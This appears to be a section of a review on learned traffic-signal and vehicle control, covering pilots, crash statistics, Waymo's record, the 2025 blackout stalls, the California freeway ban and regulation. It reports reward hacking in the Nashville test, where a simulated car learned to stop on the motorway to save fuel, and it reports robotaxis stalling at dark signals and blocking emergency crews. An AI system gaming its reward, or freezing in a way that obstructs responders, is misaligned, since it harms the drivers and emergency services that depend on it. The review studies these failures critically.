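A tampered-with detector can mislead a controller in the same way as a broken one. In simulations, false reports can cause long queues at signals that trust data from individual vehicles. In cooperative learning experiments outside traffic, one misbehaving agent can badly damage a team trained only with reliable partners. The harm depends heavily on how much each agent relies on the others.

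The accidental failures above give some idea of how much damage an attack could do, since a controller receives the same input from a false zero as from a dead detector. But an attacker can choose the time and place that do the most damage, so tests with random faults give little information about the worst case.

The usual defences against false counts compare several data sources and switch to a fixed signal plan when the sources disagree. The phase list and the signal monitor still block conflicting greens, so false counts mainly cause long waits, which could delay an ambulance.

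### Learned signals on real streets

Some developers test their software on real signal hardware connected to a simulated road, or build a detailed simulation of one particular site. *Sim2Signal* points out that developers test such systems as a whole, so it is hard to tell which part of the design closed the gap between simulation and the real road. The next step is a trial at a live junction.

In August 2025, the town of San Anselmo, California, began using an AI-based controller to run the traffic signals at "The Hub", the busiest junction in Marin County. Cameras track cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians in three dimensions. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the system simulates upcoming traffic up to 10 times a second, then picks the signal plan that is best for throughput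 or safety from those engineers allow.

The department's entry gives a reduction of about 30 per cent in time spent at the junction. Other figures are less firm. In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the town's public works director estimated a reduction of about 25 per cent between 4 and 6 pm. The reporter Ruth Dusseault wrote that, according to town officials, the pilot "may have" cut delays by more than 30 per cent. An interviewee quoted in Governing said that the statistics still had to be worked out and that the evidence from drivers was anecdotal.

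None of the published figures includes the length of the comparison or the dates of the earlier period. The dates matter for the percentage because August traffic differs from term-time traffic. The length matters for the combined saving of 91 hours that the department also reports. With 30,000 drivers a day, that is about 11 seconds per driver if the comparison covered one day, but only about a third of a second per trip if it covered a month.

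San Anselmo's system does not appear to use multi-agent learning. It controlled a single junction, and it chooses a plan by simulating the results of each one, not by following a policy learned through trial and error. Governing reports that the town has a $250,000 grant to extend the system to all 12 of its traffic lights, and that the junctions will then be able to communicate. The first installation cost about $30,000, mostly for cameras.

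San Jose uses machine learning to give buses priority at signals. The city reports that a two-route pilot begun in 2023 halved the time buses spent waiting at red lights, according to Local News Matters' *AI traffic lights speed up San Jose buses* (2026). The figure doesn't include drivers on cross streets, who may wait longer when a bus gets an early green. In Boston, Google's Project Green Light uses driving data to recommend changes to existing signal plans, according to the City of Boston, but engineers receive these recommendations and the system does not control the lights.

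*Traffic-R1* (2025) describes a system closer to those this field simulates. It is a language model that learned signal control partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and junctions running it can exchange messages. Its developers report that it manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day and that average queues are over 5 per cent shorter.

A 5 per cent improvement takes much longer to detect than a 30 per cent one. If the average delay at a junction varies by 10 per cent from day to day for ordinary reasons, five days with the old controller and five with the new one are enough to detect a 30 per cent improvement. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement reliably takes about 63 days with each. Switching between the controllers in alternate weeks would also keep seasonal changes from favouring one of them.

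Gains of this size don't require learning. The City of Hayward's *Smart tech improving traffic flow on Tennyson Road, Winton Avenue/D Street* (2026) reports that average westbound speed on one road rose from 16 to 22 mph in the morning when the California city installed adaptive signals, which the city doesn't describe as learned. Showing that learning caused an improvement would require a trial that compares the learned system with a well-tuned conventional one at the same junction.

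### A hundred cars near Nashville

The largest road test of learned speed control took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, carmakers and public agencies, sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form when one driver brakes a little and each driver behind brakes slightly harder, until cars further back have to stop. A car that leaves a slightly larger gap and keeps a steady speed can absorb part of the wave, which helps the drivers behind it.

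The researchers trained the controller in a simulator that replayed speeds recorded on the same motorway. One learning car followed the recorded traffic, with simulated human drivers behind it. Its reward included the fuel used by those drivers as well as its own, much like a neighbourhood reward for signals. The reward also covered comfort and reasonable gaps.

When saving fuel dominated the reward, the car learned to stop in the middle of the motorway, because a stationary car uses the least fuel. This is the same kind of failure as in the Flow experiment, where a car blocked the ramp. The researchers prevented the stopping by setting minimum and maximum gaps that changed with the traffic and by adjusting the weights in the reward.

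On the road, the learned policy set the target speed and following distance of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control instead of operating the brakes or accelerator directly. The cruise control itself kept a distance from the car in front, so it acted as a safety layer under the policy, and a human driver could take over at any time. A separate program supplied information about traffic further ahead, so the car could slow down before it reached a jam.

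Roadside cameras recorded the movements of all the vehicles, and the researchers used a model to estimate fuel consumption from those movements. They reported a trend of 15 to 20 per cent lower energy use around the controlled cars, along with more even speeds. Nearby drivers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to drive differently because of it.

The fuel result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it is an estimate from video rather than a direct measurement. It also depends on comparing drivers near the controlled cars with drivers further away, who may have been in different traffic. Comparing several days with the controllers on to several with them off would make the effect clearer.

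Each car in the test ran a copy of a policy trained as a single learner, and the cars did not negotiate with one another, so this was not multi-agent learning in the strict sense. The test does show that a policy trained on recorded traffic can run on 100 ordinary cars among human drivers, provided an established safety system can override it.

### What a short trial can show about crashes

Delay builds up with every car, so a trial of a few weeks can measure it. Crashes are too rare for that. If crashes happen independently, and a trial of a given length would normally have m of them, the chance of seeing none is

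e⁻ᵐ

If each of the 100 cars near Nashville drove 100 km a day for five days, they would cover 50,000 km in all. At the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.06. The trial would therefore have a 94 per cent chance of passing without a crash even if the cars were no safer than human drivers, and a 73 per cent chance if they were five times as dangerous.

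We can be reasonably sure that a system is no worse than human drivers only if the chance of a crash-free run by luck is small, say 5 per cent. That requires m to be about 3, so the same 100 cars would have to drive 2.4 million km without a crash, which would take 240 days. Showing that they crash a fifth less often than people would take about 150 million km, or 40 years at that pace.

Crashes at a single junction are also too rare to show quickly whether a new signal controller improves safety. If a junction has five reported crashes a year, detecting a 30 per cent reduction takes about 16 years at that junction, or one year at 16 similar ones, even if engineers know the old crash rate exactly. Cities tend to install new technology at junctions with bad recent crash records. Some of those records are bad by chance and would improve without any change, so a simple before-and-after comparison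 can wrongly attribute that improvement to the new controller.

Trials could count near misses instead, and cameras like San Anselmo's already track everyone at the junction. These counts would show whether a new controller makes drivers brake hard more often, but like simulated conflicts, they would not show how many people it injures.

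## Crash and incident records from public roads

Commercial robotaxis now cover enough distance for their crash rates to be measured, which isn't possible in a short trial. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of these cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

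### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
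| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, car and cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The comparison counts every crash in which another road user touched a moving Waymo, whoever was at fault. In nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the Waymo was hit from behind, which a car can do little to prevent.

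The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. If Waymo drove the same distance again with the same true rate, the count could plausibly be anywhere from about one to nine. Even nine would be about 85 per cent below the human figure. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable result.

### How Waymo built the benchmark

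The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo includes only data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

The first correction is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 2.8. If a robotaxi does three-fifths of its driving downtown, the fairer benchmark is 4.4, the rate human drivers would average with that mix of streets. Waymo makes this correction area by area, weighting the human rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there.

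The second adjustment is for unreported crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, whereas companies like Waymo have to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore adjusts human drivers' injury-crash rate upward, to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own vehicles. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower, instead of 82.

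Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two to the human count because the human mileage includes the distance driven by both cars. Counting it as one crash would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are, since a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using legally required crash reports and the method of a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which Waymo also published. Outsiders can download the underlying data and repeat the calculation.

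The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS is separate from Waymo, although Waymo's data page quotes the institute's research chief in a section on research partners. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo reports an 84 per cent reduction in injury crashes there, so the result for a single city may depend on which crashes researchers count.

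### Criticisms and gaps

Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. For example, the California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that companies testing or running autonomous vehicles reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months. That total includes contacts that no human driver would report. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

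Several differences between the two groups remain after Waymo's adjustments:

- **Time of day.** Crash rates are higher late at night, but the figures for human driving are yearly averages, so Waymo can't correct for this.
- **The drivers.** The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people. It answers whether replacing average drivers would reduce crashes, not whether the software beats a careful driver.
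- **The cars.** Newer vehicles tend to protect people better. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's were 92 per cent below those of all human drivers and 90 per cent below those of people in recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.
- **Empty seats.** Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and only 32.3 million of them with passengers. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. But crashes that opened an airbag, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82 per cent.

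The comparison also leaves out two kinds of harm that matter for groups of cars. The first is a collision between two other cars caused by a Waymo's movement, when nothing touches the Waymo. Waymo excludes these crashes because police records don't count an untouched car either. The second is a car blocking an ambulance, which no crash table includes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, alongside the lower crash risk.

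### What the record says about training

Waymo's record is strong evidence about its service on city streets, but not for multi-agent reinforcement learning. The figures cover the whole service, including its sensors, several generations of software, the choice of streets and the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo says its cars' experience includes simulation as well as road miles, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) opens with the need for several kinds of sensor. The crash data can't isolate the effect of any one training method, and they don't show that the cars learned as a group or shared a reward.

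The crash data help put the simulations in perspective. Waymo's cars were in one injury crash every 2.4 million km, while the simulated cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with 30 minutes of human driving had an at-fault collision of some kind about every 14 km. The two rates measure different things, but the simulated rate is not a usable forecast of safety on the road.

### When caution blocked the streets

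The most serious group failure on record occurred in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and Waymo's cars waited at dark signals for remote confirmation. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the worst hours, and one car can account for several of them. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

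For the other stops, people had to retrieve the cars. SFCTA counts at least 63 such retrievals, two of them by emergency crews. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

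Waymo's account differs mainly in emphasis. Its representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote assistants it has per car. Without those numbers, outsiders can't check whether the backlog of requests explains the whole failure.

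According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's director for driving behaviour, Chinmay Jain, testified that the cars coped with the early part of the power cut. Requests for remote confirmation then grew as the evening went on. If ten assistants each needed a minute per request, together they could answer 600 an hour. Waits would be short at 100 requests an hour, but at 900 the queue would grow by 300 an hour, and after one hour a new request would take 30 minutes to reach the front. Cars waiting in the road also create jams in which other cars may need help.

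Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests two further possibilities. The system may have sorted and assigned requests badly, which would make delays worse than a shortage of staff alone, or the assistants may have given advice that the cars' software refused to follow.

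Waymo says it can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals no longer have to send requests (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The update removes one cause of simultaneous requests, but it doesn't show that the fleet could handle a different event that made all the cars send requests at once.

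A reward for arriving unharmed would not have taught the cars to avoid this, because a waiting car gets 0 whether it is at the kerb or blocking a fire engine. A team reward that counted other people's delays could be different in the two cases, but to learn from it the cars would need a simulator with dark signals, emergency vehicles and remote staff who may not respond in time.

### Jams at a festival, on a hill and in Austin

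San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and to gaps in state rules, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He also cited reports that the manual controls emergency crews use to move the cars had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on what it had learned. The city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that day, so the robotaxis weren't the only cause.

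Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling cars ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. This suggests another way a fleet can make its own situation worse, if a jam keeps electric cars idling until some run out of power and the stranded cars then lengthen the jam.

In some smaller incidents, self-driving cars got in each other's way directly. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymos touched while turning around on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third coming down the hill couldn't get past. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes the company as describing "minor contact at low speed". The cars presumably ran much the same software. Self-play is supposed to make such encounters easy, but this incident isn't evidence for or against it, because Waymo hasn't said how the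 cars learned to turn around near one another.

*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a Waymo that turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla robotaxi stuck between it and another Waymo. The incident resembles the clash of conventions that researchers see between separately trained policies, but it began with a driving error. Two human drivers facing a car in the wrong lane could also have got stuck until one of them reversed.

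These anecdotes show that such failures happen, but they can't establish how often, partly because bystanders film robotaxis more often than ordinary cars. Calculating a rate would require a count of all encounters between driverless cars, which companies don't publish.

### The bar on freeway driving in California

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving without a human on the state's freeways, citing two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

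The California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the DMV's reason, that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that this continued after earlier corrective measures and restrictions.

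Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It also called the episodes "largely isolated", which is hard to reconcile with its own record. The company had already stopped freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and its June federal recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones.

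Waymo's cars crash far less than human drivers on city streets, but they repeatedly drove into places where road workers had no protection. The crash comparison covers only city streets, and it would not include an entry that hurt nobody. The DMV acted on near misses, which a regulator has to do to intervene before a worker dies.

Three cars entering one closure also illustrate a risk of running the same software in every car. Suppose each of three drivers has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a set of cones. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three misread the cones is one in a million. If the three cars run one policy and see nearly the same scene, that chance is close to 1 per cent. Shared software also means that one update can correct the whole fleet afterwards.

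The DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. It has given no date.

### Crashes before and after adaptive signals

The closest thing to a crash record for traffic lights controlled by reinforcement learning comes from adaptive signals. Most adaptive signals in use, including SCOOT and SCATS, don't use reinforcement learning. Engineers usually compare crashes at a junction before and after installing the signals, but this comparison can be misleading for several reasons.

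Suppose a junction had 21 crashes in the three years before the change and 15 in the three years after. That looks like a 29 per cent reduction. But similar junctions averaged only 12 crashes in the earlier period, so part of this one's bad record was probably bad luck. The empirical Bayes method, a standard correction, combines the two numbers:

expected crashes = w × (average of similar junctions) + (1 − w) × (own record)

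w = 1/(1 + k × average of similar junctions)

Here k measures how much similar junctions really differ. When they differ little, k is small and the method gives more weight to the average. If k is 0.25, w is also 0.25, and the expected number is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 21 = 18.75, so the reduction shrinks to 20 per cent.

Suppose that crashes fell by 8 per cent over the same years at junctions where nothing changed, perhaps because people drove less. The expected number of crashes is then 17.25, and the reduction is 13 per cent. A difference of about two crashes at one junction could easily be due to chance. Across 40 junctions with the same figures, 600 crashes against an expected 690 would be convincing evidence of a reduction.

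Other causes of a change in crashes are harder to adjust for. Cities often introduce better detectors, brighter signal heads or longer clearance intervals at the same time as the adaptive controller, and any of these alone might prevent crashes. Smoother traffic can draw drivers from parallel streets and move crashes with them, which a study of only the improved road may miss. Fewer stops should mean fewer rear-end crashes, but the remaining crashes could happen at higher speeds, so a study should report injuries separately from total crashes.

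Even a careful study of this kind can't vouch for a learned controller, which may show phases in an order that drivers don't expect.

### What authorities ask for first

California's rules for autonomous vehicles, updated in April 2026, are among the most detailed. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for a commercial permit. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

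The mileage alone is too low to prove much. A car with five times the human rate of injury crashes would still have a 39 per cent chance of finishing a 50,000-mile phase without an injury crash. Most of the evidence for safety must therefore come from the safety case.

Several of the rules address group failures. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to move the cars by hand. Local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. Companies must also report how often their cars get stuck, along with system failures and hard braking. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or speed without withdrawing the whole permit.

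A two-minute deadline helps little if the cars in the area are already blocking one another. The permits also go to one company at a time, so a company could meet every condition without showing how its cars behave around a competitor's.

A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, oversees passenger services. While it was considering a request from Waymo in 2026, its staff asked for more information on how the company protects riders during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026). San Diego's public transport operator had filed a protest against the request.

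The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Providers of such systems have to assess risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and robust. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

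A learned signal controller may not fall under this heading. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A conflict monitor fits that description better than a program that chooses phases to shorten queues. The Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for self-driving cars to the EU's separate laws on vehicle approval.
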